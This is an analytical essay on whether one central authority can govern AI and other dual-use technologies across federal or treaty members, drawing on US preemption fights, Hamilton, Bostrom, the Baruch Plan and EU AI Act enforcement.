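# Whether one central authority can control an advanced technology across many self-governing polities

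## What a central authority controls and what its members keep

Governments often share the job of controlling a dangerous technology. A federal government shares it with its states, the European Union with its member countries, and a treaty organisation with the countries that joined the treaty. In each case, a *central authority* makes rules to bind several governments or the people under them. Its *members* are the governments under it that keep powers of their own. A member's *autonomy* consists of the powers it can use without the central authority's permission and that the authority cannot take away on its own. The question is when a central authority can control a technology even though its members have autonomy and it often has to work through them.

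Most of the technologies at issue are *dual-use*, meaning they have both peaceful and seriously harmful uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of the EU's export rules, defines the term more narrowly, as items, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The wider sense suits the question better because a small group with a pathogen or a computer program can do great harm without an army. Dual use also makes the politics hard, because a member that obeys a strict rule may give up benefits in medicine, energy or trade along with the danger. It can therefore have an honest reason to want a looser rule than the centre does.

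### Washington and the states

In the United States, for example, Congress had still passed no comprehensive law on AI in late 2026. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants one national standard, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

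President Trump tried to stop state AI laws without an act of Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging these laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, asked for comment on a statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

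Six months after the president's warning, states were regulating AI more and more, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 act with a law that relies on notices and that, in EPIC's view, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the old act, but no court had ruled, so Colorado shows at most that a pending lawsuit can lead a state to change its law.

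Lawyers call it *preemption* when a central law displaces members' laws. A preemptive law can be a *ceiling*, which stops members from going further than the centre, or a *floor*, which lets members keep stricter laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers only developers that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its original form is close to a ceiling, because it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would turn the clause into a floor, though the full text had not yet come out.

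Few people in the dispute want one level of government to do everything. The National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed nearly the same division, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handling children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that his own bill in Utah would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. The federal bill covers much the same ground. National and local risks are harder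 to separate when both levels of government want to regulate the same developer.

### From unitary state to treaty

How much power a member keeps depends first on the kind of union it belongs to. In a unitary state, the central legislature can give powers to regions and take them back at will, so the regions have no autonomy in the strict sense, though they may still have considerable influence. China is a unitary state, and Wu finds in *Techno-Federalism* that its local governments have played a pivotal role in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it.

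Members of a federation hold their powers more securely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) explains that a constitution divides the powers, neither level of government can change the division alone, and both act directly on citizens. The federal court that settles disputes about the division can still shift it, often towards the centre. Within their own fields, members need not follow the centre. *Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026) notes that states and provinces that disagree with a national AI strategy may reject it and write their own. It also describes members that fall short because they lack money and staff, and names Pakistan, Ethiopia and Brazil as places where national plans have been slow to take effect locally. A central authority that mistakes this lack of capacity for refusal will choose the wrong remedy. The paper's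 evidence is a two-day workshop of 17 experts, which can show that such shortfalls exist but not how large they are.

A confederation is looser than a federation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its members can typically leave legally and veto many decisions. The centre has no tax base or electorate of its own, and its decisions bind the members but not their citizens directly. The American states formed a confederation between 1776 and 1787. Scholars call the European Union a hybrid because it has only some of these features. For example, its law does reach individuals. In August 2026, Euronews reported in its Hungarian edition that new EU rules on AI applied to everyday users as well as to technology companies (*Új uniós AI-szabályok a mindennapi felhasználókra is vonatkoznak*, 2026). EU countries keep the right to leave, a veto on some subjects, and nearly all of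 the police, officials and tax revenue.

The *treaty regime*, which consists of a treaty and the body and procedures that apply it, is at the far end. Its members keep every power they have not signed away. They decide whether to join and can usually withdraw. They alone hold power over the people and firms on their territory, so a treaty body that wants a laboratory closed has to ask the host country's government.

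Unions of the same kind can differ a lot, and members of the same union may keep different powers. Canada, Spain, India and the EU all give some members rights that others lack. A union's label is therefore only a rough guide to what its centre can do about a particular technology.

### Laws for governments and laws for persons

*The Federalist 15* is a sharper guide, though it is older than any of these technologies. Alexander Hamilton published it in a New York newspaper in December 1787, under the pen name Publius, while the American states were deciding whether to replace their confederation with the present Constitution. He argued for the change. The confederation's "great and radical vice", he wrote, was "legislation for states or governments" instead of for the individuals in them. Congress could ask the states for men and money but could not raise either from citizens. Its resolutions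 were binding law in theory, but in practice they were "mere recommendations, which the States observe or disregard at their option".

A ban on making a certain virus could be written as a law for governments ("Every member shall stop its laboratories from making it") or as a law for persons ("No laboratory shall make it"). The second version assumes that companies and institutes count as persons, as they do in most legal systems. Both versions have the same aim, but if a laboratory made the virus, the laboratory would breach the second, while its government would breach the first by failing to stop it.

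Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty for disobedience is only advice. Either courts or military force can impose the penalty. Courts can punish individuals, but they cannot in the last resort make a state obey, because only an army can enforce a sentence against a state. He concluded that an authority that legislates only for governments must treat every breach as a cause of war or let it pass.

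He also gave reasons to expect breaches. People who hold power resent outside control of it. Members of a group worry less about their reputation than a person acting alone, because they share the blame. Each state government would judge every central measure for itself, by its local interests and without knowing the national situation, and under the confederation thirteen governments had to agree before any important measure took full effect. At first the states complied unequally. The more faithful ones then saw that others were doing less, asked why they should carry more than their share, and withdrew their support one after another.

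Hamilton was writing for a campaign, and he relies mainly on one failed confederation, with a brief mention of the broken European alliances of the early eighteenth century. He also concludes too quickly that without a court, a centre can enforce its decisions only with an army. A centre can withhold money, as Trump's order does with broadband funds. A central court can also act against a member without soldiers by refusing to apply the member's law, and the Justice Department's suits against state AI laws depend on that power. Courts find it much harder to make a government take action, such as hiring inspectors or closing a laboratory. Hamilton's argument is strongest against commands of that sort, and controlling a dangerous technology requires many of them.

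He thought a treaty league could work for defined purposes if it set out the time, place and quantity in writing and left "nothing to future discretion". It would last as long as the good faith of its parties. But he thought a standing power to issue new orders to governments that remain sovereign was unworkable. That is awkward for a technology that changes fast, because rules with every detail fixed in advance go out of date, and updating them requires the discretion that sovereign members resist.

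### Who carries the rule out

Whom a rule applies to and who enforces it are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them when it describes how Hamilton and his co-author James Madison proposed to remedy partial compliance, through enforcement by the centre and through central decisions that apply directly to individuals. Under *direct enforcement*, the central authority's own staff inspect, license or punish, while under *delegated enforcement* the members' officials apply the central rule.

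Hamilton seems to hold two views on delegation. In *The Federalist 15* he saw "little prospect" that the centre's measures would be executed if they depended on the members' administrations. Three weeks later, in *The Federalist 27* (1787), he counted such help as a strength of the proposed constitution. Because federal laws would reach individual citizens, the federal government could use each state's ordinary magistrates to execute them. Every state legislator, officer and judge would also take an oath to observe those laws.

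The two passages are consistent only if what matters most is whom the law is addressed to. Under the confederation, a state legislature first had to decide whether to act on a request from Congress, whereas under the Constitution a state judge hearing a case would apply a law already in force. That difference is real, but Hamilton's view of human nature gives reason to doubt his optimism. A state's officers may resent outside control as much as its legislature does, despite their oath. The second essay is also a forecast, because the government it describes did not yet exist when he wrote it.

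Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, and each has a modern example.

| | The authority's own staff enforce | The members' officials enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule addresses persons** | The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. | EU law sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and leaves most of the policing to national authorities. |
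| **The rule addresses governments** | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. | Governments that join the Biological Weapons Convention renounce such weapons, and each sees to the ban at home because the treaty has no inspectors. |

Hamilton complained about the bottom right of the table, and both his remedies are in the top row. He did not consider the bottom left, where an authority sends its own people to watch governments it cannot put on trial. Nuclear inspectors, for example, can look and report but cannot arrest anyone.

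A single law can also fall into more than one category. The FRONTIER Act would place duties on AI developers and forbid state legislatures to pass certain laws. Either part could succeed while the other failed.

### Four tasks of control

"Control" covers at least four tasks, and an authority can succeed at some and fail at the rest, so the word is too broad to judge any of these arrangements by.

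The central authority has to *set the rule*, which means agreeing on one that covers the danger and changing it when the technology changes. By early December 2026, the US federal government had not done this for AI. It had an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute. Vetoes and delay make the task harder. Keith reports that Fiefia objected to a federal bill's three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A central rule that nobody could amend for three years would have the same fault.

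The central authority has to detect breaches. This is easy when the breach is a public act, such as a new Connecticut statute that anyone in Washington can read. It is much harder when the breach happens inside a laboratory or data centre, and hardest when the member's government is helping to hide it.

The central authority has to *correct* violations, which means that the forbidden activity stops or the member changes course. Punishment can lead to correction but doesn't prove it has happened, since a member can pay a fine every year and carry on. Correction can also happen without punishment, as it perhaps did in Colorado.

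The central authority also has to *keep members in*. An American state cannot lawfully leave the union, but EU countries and the parties to most treaties can lawfully withdraw. Members can also undermine the authority without formally leaving. In Hamilton's account, the states never left the confederation, but they stopped paying for it and carrying out its measures, which brought the central government to a standstill.

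The choice of enforcer also affects citizens' loyalty to the centre. Hamilton expected citizens to grow attached to a central government that they met in daily life, and to feel little for one "at a distance and out of sight". Delegating enforcement to members saves the centre the cost of its own staff, but people then deal with the member's officials instead of the centre's. A treaty body has even less contact with the public, and may find few defenders inside a country whose government decides to leave.

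The tasks also conflict. An authority can keep all its members by writing a rule too mild for anyone to mind, or by not inspecting closely. If it inspects closely and punishes every breach, the members with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave, and they may be the ones the rule was meant to restrain.

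## The argument for a single authority, premise by premise

The case for putting one authority over all the governments that share a technology rests on five claims:

1. The harm crosses borders.
2. One member can cause it alone.
3. Each member gains by being laxer than the rest.
4. Voluntary coordination between members fails.
5. The members can set up a single authority and will obey it.

Someone who accepts all five premises should expect a single authority to reduce the danger. The authority may still not be worth having, because it may be dangerous itself. Each premise is true of some technologies and false of others, so an argument that works for an engineered virus may fail for car exhaust.

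### How far the harm travels

When SARS, a new respiratory disease, broke out in China in 2002, the authorities kept it secret. It later spread around the world within weeks. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that China had no legal duty to report the outbreak, because the international health rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

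Other harms are more local, like the smog over Los Angeles in the early 1960s. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that one strand of economic theory would assign each problem to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. By that test, pollution of the Great Lakes calls for an arrangement between only the United States and Canada. A harm that crosses borders justifies an authority covering the area it affects, which may be much smaller than the world.

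### When one member is enough

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Safety from a pandemic is a global public good. Barrett classifies such goods by whose efforts determine how much everyone gets. His 2006 chapter has three classes, and his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) also treats mutual restraint as a separate class. The asteroid and non-proliferation examples below come from AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good*, which applies his scheme.

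| Class | What the outcome depends on | Example | Effect of one lax member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest effort by any one country or coalition | Deflecting an asteroid | None, if another country acts |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any country | Eradicating a disease | Everyone loses the good |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gases | Everyone loses a little, in proportion to the member's size |
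| Mutual restraint | What countries refrain from doing | Nuclear non-proliferation | Depends on what the member does and who copies it |

The claim that one member can cause the harm alone is plainly true only of weakest-link problems, such as eradicating a disease. A disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. Campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed, and smallpox was the only success when Barrett wrote. He puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, since a pathogen released anywhere threatens everyone.

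Suppose each of *n* members has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 50 members at 1 per cent each, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent.

But that figure doesn't show that a rule has to reach everybody. Suppose a rule removes the whole risk wherever it applies, and compare a harm that simply falls in proportion to coverage:

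| Members the rule does not reach | Yearly risk, at 1% each | Yearly risk, at 10% each | Remaining share of a proportional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 2% |

If each of the 50 members has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, covering 40 of them removes about three quarters of that year's risk. This is close to the four fifths it would remove if the harm were proportional to the number of uncovered members. If each member's chance is 10 per cent, the same coverage removes only about a third. Universal coverage matters most when each uncovered member is very dangerous, or when the danger lasts a long time. A single holdout with a 1 per cent yearly risk has about a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster within fifty years, the same as fifty such members in one year. Partial coverage then gives people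 time, which is valuable if they use it to develop a vaccine or another defence.

These numbers are only illustrations, and assuming that accidents are independent can mislead. If all 50 members bought the same faulty laboratory equipment, their accidents would tend to happen together, and the yearly chance of at least one would be closer to 1 per cent than to 40. A country with no relevant laboratories adds almost nothing to the risk, so the number of capable members matters more than the number of governments.

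### The urn and the easy bomb

Some inventions might give so many people so much power that even one lax state would be intolerable. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

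In his main thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined case, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Keeping the method secret would fail, because students would soon rediscover it. Threats would fail too, because some people would use the weapon whatever the punishment. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they could plausibly number more than one in a million, which would be more than fifty people in a country of 50 million.

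The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, no institution can reliably make states cooperate on vital matters, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

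Bostrom sees two general remedies, near-perfect preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. He illustrates the policing with an imagined system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software scans the recordings for suspicious acts. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governance between states matters because a state might decline to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy. He argues that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the rest of the world could not accept even one such state.

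He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

Even if the urn holds a black ball, a central authority might not recognise it. Bostrom allows for technologies whose danger is hidden, so that even well-coordinated governments would choose to go ahead with them. He cites Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test that scientists expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. A world authority that relied on a calculation like that would make the same mistake, and its decision would apply to every polity.

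The authority could itself cause a disaster. Bostrom acknowledges that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal something better. The earlier formula applies here with years in place of members, so a 1 per cent yearly chance of capture comes to about 63 per cent over a century. Capture might be as permanent as the catastrophe the authority was meant to prevent. Bostrom does not settle whether the protection is worth this risk. His argument supports only a power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. A narrow mandate would limit what the authority may lawfully do, but a successor who ignored the mandate could still use the surveillance system.

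### Whether laxity pays

Suppose a member can spend *c* a year to remove its yearly risk *p* of causing a disaster that would cost each of the *n* members *L*. If nobody else poses a risk, removing it is worth *pL* to that member and about *npL* to the whole group. The member will act alone only when *c* is below *pL*, so it will be too lax when *c* lies between *pL* and *npL*. With 50 members, a 1 per cent risk and a loss of $1,000 billion each, a member would spend up to $10 billion a year, although up to $500 billion would be worth spending for the group.

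The other members' laxity weakens the motive further. If each of the other 49 runs a 1 per cent risk, the chance that none of them causes the disaster is only 61 per cent, and the $10 billion shrinks to about $6 billion. If each runs a 10 per cent risk, it shrinks to less than $0.1 billion. Barrett expects something similar in defence against bioterrorism. Because no country can count on the others to stop an attack, each is likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

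Some governments are lax because they don't trust others to be strict, which makes their own caution look futile. They would gladly be strict if they had that trust, so reassurance may be more effective than punishment. Other governments are lax because they hope to attract business. Simon Chesterman writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) that most states outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere.

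American states have sometimes regulated before the federal government did, as Fu and Phillips-Robins show. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Other states, including New York and Pennsylvania, then considered limits of their own, and car makers began asking for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode the states' rules but let California seek a waiver to keep its own.

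In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect only if enough other states joined them, which suggests they were willing to be strict but not to go first. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. The central authority was laxer than the member state in this case, though the federal law may have been an improvement, since many experts thought Vermont's rule was a bad one.

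Both rules covered goods sold in the state, so a manufacturer could not escape them by moving its factory. Competition between states probably puts more pressure on them to loosen rules on laboratories, because a company can do its research elsewhere and still sell the results at home.

### Many authorities instead of one

Countries sometimes coordinate without any authority above them. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 because its neighbours already did, and nobody had to enforce the change. Problems are harder when countries are tempted to cheat, because their partners then need a threat that is both severe and credible. Two countries can manage this more easily than many, as Barrett explains. If Canada resumes polluting the Great Lakes, it makes sense for the United States to do the same, and both know it. In a large group, countries that stop working on the common good to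 punish one defector may only hurt themselves. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, after the United States refused to ratify it.

Even large groups of governments sometimes cooperate. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to eliminate almost 100 chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Barrett judged it a spectacular success. But he thinks a treaty may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods, because countries are free to stay out and one country's absence can spoil the result. The constitution of the World Health Organization reduces this problem by binding every member to the organization's health regulations unless the member explicitly rejects them, which makes participation the default while keeping it voluntary.

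The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought people too readily assume that the only alternative to one central authority is chaos. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed for centuries. The successful groups had clear boundaries, and their members monitored one another and punished a first breach lightly and repeated ones more heavily. Where the resource was large, the groups nested small governing bodies inside bigger ones.

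She called a system with many independent centres of decision *polycentric*, and applied the idea to climate change in a 2009 paper for the World Bank. She argued that cities, states and firms need not wait for a world treaty and can cut emissions now, gain local benefits such as cleaner air, and learn from one another's results. Cooperation at these levels can also build the trust that a larger agreement needs. She admitted that the approach suffers from free riding, conflicting policies and leakage, in which the activity moves to places without the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, expected AI governance to take a similar form, with some intergovernmental bodies open to all states, others limited to selected states, and other arrangements that include companies and civil society.

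Ostrom's evidence applies only partly to dangerous technology. The commons in her book served between 50 and 15,000 people, who could often see whether a neighbour was taking too much water. A government cannot so easily see what a foreign laboratory is doing. Climate change is also an aggregate-effort problem, in which every cut in emissions helps, whereas a weakest-link problem may remain unsolved even after many local efforts succeed.

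The argument for local experiment has a similar limit, because it sets aside spillovers, the effects of one place's choices on others, which are where the case for a single authority begins. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic version in 1932, in his dissent when the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. He wrote that a state may serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The economist Wallace Oates made the condition precise in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If central provision is no cheaper and one district's choices do not affect another's, people are at least as well off when each district chooses its own level of a service as they would be under any uniform level.

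Fu and Phillips-Robins, whose study the Carnegie Endowment published, asked when Congress has in fact displaced state law on new technologies. They found three main purposes:

- preventing conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry;
- restraining an outlier state that would effectively set the rules for everyone;
- drawing on federal expertise, especially in national security.

They set a high bar for using such powers. Differences between state laws justify using them only if the market is truly national and the savings from a large market outweigh the benefits of local choice. An outlier state's law justifies action only if it is flawed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. When Congress removes state rules, it normally replaces them with a federal one.

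Writing about AI in September 2025, they found the case for federal rules strongest for the development of general-purpose models and weaker for uses such as screening mortgage applications, where states know the local market. They also warned that a single regulator can become a bottleneck. Their criteria describe what Congress has done, and they acknowledge that Congress has not always struck the right balance.

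The strongest argument against experiment is that some harm is irreversible. A country can repeal a bad food-labeling rule, but if its loose rule on pathogens starts a pandemic that kills billions, other countries will learn of the mistake too late to avoid the harm. Waiting for the danger to become clear may not work either. Bostrom notes that negotiations between states can drag on for decades, while a disaster might come with only hours or days of warning.

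This answer justifies central limits only on the few activities that could cause such harm, and it does not justify a ban on stricter local rules. A member that tries stricter safety rules does not endanger the others in the way that one trying looser rules does. The central rule should therefore set a minimum safety standard, so that Ostrom's many authorities can still try different policies that meet or exceed it and compare the results.

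### The Baruch Plan

The evidence that governments will not coordinate voluntarily also counts against their accepting a central authority, because they would have to agree to create it. A government that refuses one rule about one weapon has even more reason to refuse a body that could issue many rules. The closest thing to a test came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb and the United Nations had set up a commission to bring atomic energy under control.

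Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare the American position. Its advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors alone could not police rival national programmes. A plant that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous activities itself, including the production of bomb material. Nations could do safer work, such as research with small quantities, under licence. A nation would then be in breach just by having a dangerous plant of its own. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its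 territory would not gain a monopoly.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen representative, presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority and added sure and swift punishment for violators. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

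Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and pass their own laws to punish violators. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Neither government proposed an order that both considered safe.

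The Soviet government also objected to international ownership, which would have given a body with a likely pro-Western majority power over part of the Soviet economy. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none to approve a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

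Acheson thought Baruch's clause on the veto was a mistake. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could stop it only by going to war, whatever the voting rules were. This is the same difficulty Hamilton raised, that no court can force a sovereign state to comply. Baruch believed that an agreement without a penalty was worthless. Both may have been right, and if so, no wording of the clause could have saved the plan.

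Historians disagree about whether better terms would have helped. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), argued that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required. On that view, a more generous American offer might have helped, but Washington was not prepared to make one. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives more weight to Stalin's determination to have his own bomb. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. That timing makes it hard to blame the veto clause alone, but it doesn't show what Stalin would have done if the United States had offered to disarm first.

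Chesterman, drawing on a history by Waqar Zaidi, describes a similar, earlier failure in aviation, when British and American internationalists tried to take air power out of national control. By 1944 the great powers had settled for national forces that governments would lend to the Security Council under special agreements. The UN Charter called for those agreements "as soon as possible", but governments have never concluded one.

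In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the UN. Governments would spread nuclear materials and expertise around the world for peaceful use, rather than gather them in one international body, and the countries that received them would promise in return not to seek the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, but national governments kept control of their nuclear plants.

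## Enforcement through the members' own officials

Most central authorities write rules and rely on the members' inspectors, prosecutors and courts to apply them. Few have run a dangerous industry with their own staff, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic energy. Members often apply the rules less strictly than the authority intended, for one of three reasons. A member may lack capacity, meaning money, skilled staff or legal powers. It may lack the will, because enforcement would mean giving up something it values. Or it may read the rule differently and believe that it already complies.

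A member may fail to enforce a central rule because it lacks the capacity, lacks the will, or disputes what the rule means. These cases can look the same to the central authority, since little enforcement happens in any of them, but they need different responses. Money and training help a member that lacks capacity but not one that lacks the will. A fine may move an unwilling government, but it leaves a poor one with even less to spend on inspectors. A dispute about meaning needs a court or other body to settle it. Members also have reasons to hide the true cause. For example, a government that doesn't want to offend a large employer would rather blame a shortage of staff.

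### Principals and agents

Economists call the general difficulty a *principal-agent problem*. A principal gives a task to an agent. Trouble arises when the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows. A homeowner who pays a builder by the hour, for example, can't easily tell slow work from difficult work. The problem would disappear if the builder cared only about the house, or if the homeowner could judge every hour of work.

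A central authority usually has less control over its agents than the homeowner does, because it cannot choose them, dismiss them or pay them by results. A national inspector applying an EU law gets her salary and budget from her own government. That government also bears most of the cost of strict enforcement, such as lost investment, while all the members share the benefit.

Delegation has advantages, though. National officials know the local firms, speak the language and often already have the power to enter premises and prosecute. No office in Brussels could check all the employers in 27 countries who use software to sort job applications.

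### Seventy agreements

A rule can also fail when everyone involved supports it. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied such a case in *Implementation* (1973). In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, mainly to create jobs for unemployed minority residents. Three years later most of the money was unspent and few of the jobs existed. The agency, the city, the port and the businesses involved all supported the project, but they had other priorities, followed different procedures and disagreed about details.

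Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the project needed. If each has an independent chance *p* of success, all 70 succeed with probability *p*⁷⁰, which is about 49 per cent when *p* is 99 per cent and about 3 per cent when *p* is 95 per cent.

By this arithmetic almost no large programme should succeed, yet many do. Elinor Bowen took up the puzzle in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982). She objected that the agreements are not independent, because early successes make later ones more likely, and negotiators can settle several points in one package. If they bundled the 70 agreements into seven packages with a 95 per cent chance each, the overall chance would rise from 3 to 70 per cent. They can also try again after a failure. A second attempt with the same odds turns *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)², which makes a large difference:

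| Chance at each agreement | All 70 succeed at the first attempt | All 70 succeed with up to two attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |

The figures in the last column hold only if failure was bad luck. A member that refused because the rule hurts its interests will probably refuse again, so trying again works better when a member was confused or lacked capacity than when it was unwilling. Repeated attempts also take time. If 70 agreements each have a 95 per cent chance of success, three or four will fail at the first attempt on average. If each failure causes a six-month delay and the steps must come one after another, the programme will run nearly two years late.

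In the Oakland project, one missing agreement could hold up everything after it, whereas members applying a central law mostly work in parallel. If each of 27 members has an independent 95 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all of them are ready is 25 per cent, but on average between 25 and 26 will be. That is enough for most laws, but not for a weakest-link risk, where everyone's safety depends on the least prepared member.

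### The AI Act and the late members

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, splits enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A separate data protection supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. The dates below come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

| Rule | Who enforces it | From when |
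|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and summarise the training material. Makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. | AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbots must identify themselves as automated, and deepfakes need a label. | National authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Nobody may offer AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. | National authorities | 2 December 2026 |
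| High-risk systems must meet safety requirements. | National authorities | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |

Before members can enforce anything, they have to decide who will do it. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) says each member needs two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and a market surveillance authority checks systems on the market. Members had to name both by 2 August 2025. Three months before the deadline, Kroet (2025) reported that members also had to pass a law setting penalties and giving the authorities their powers, and that at least half of them had not made clear whom they would choose.

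A month after the deadline, only seven of the 27 member states had named a market surveillance authority, according to ECO's *Portugal is not alone*. France, Germany and Italy were among those that had not. By November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, 11 had finished this step, the easiest part of the job, and 16 were still late, according to a count that 72news.ru credits to Politico. *Ευρώπη* (2026), in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen no authority, and that the other ten had made only provisional decisions that still needed formal approval. The Commission confirmed the figures.

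Low urgency seems a better guess at the reason for the delays than size or federalism. Business groups were already calling for a postponement in September 2025, and the EU did later postpone the high-risk rules, which make up much of the national authorities' work, so governments lost little by being slow. Size is a poor explanation because Cyprus, Latvia, Luxembourg and Slovenia were among the first seven. Federalism may have slowed Austria and Belgium, but the other four countries without an authority are unitary, and Spain, whose regions are powerful, was on the early list.

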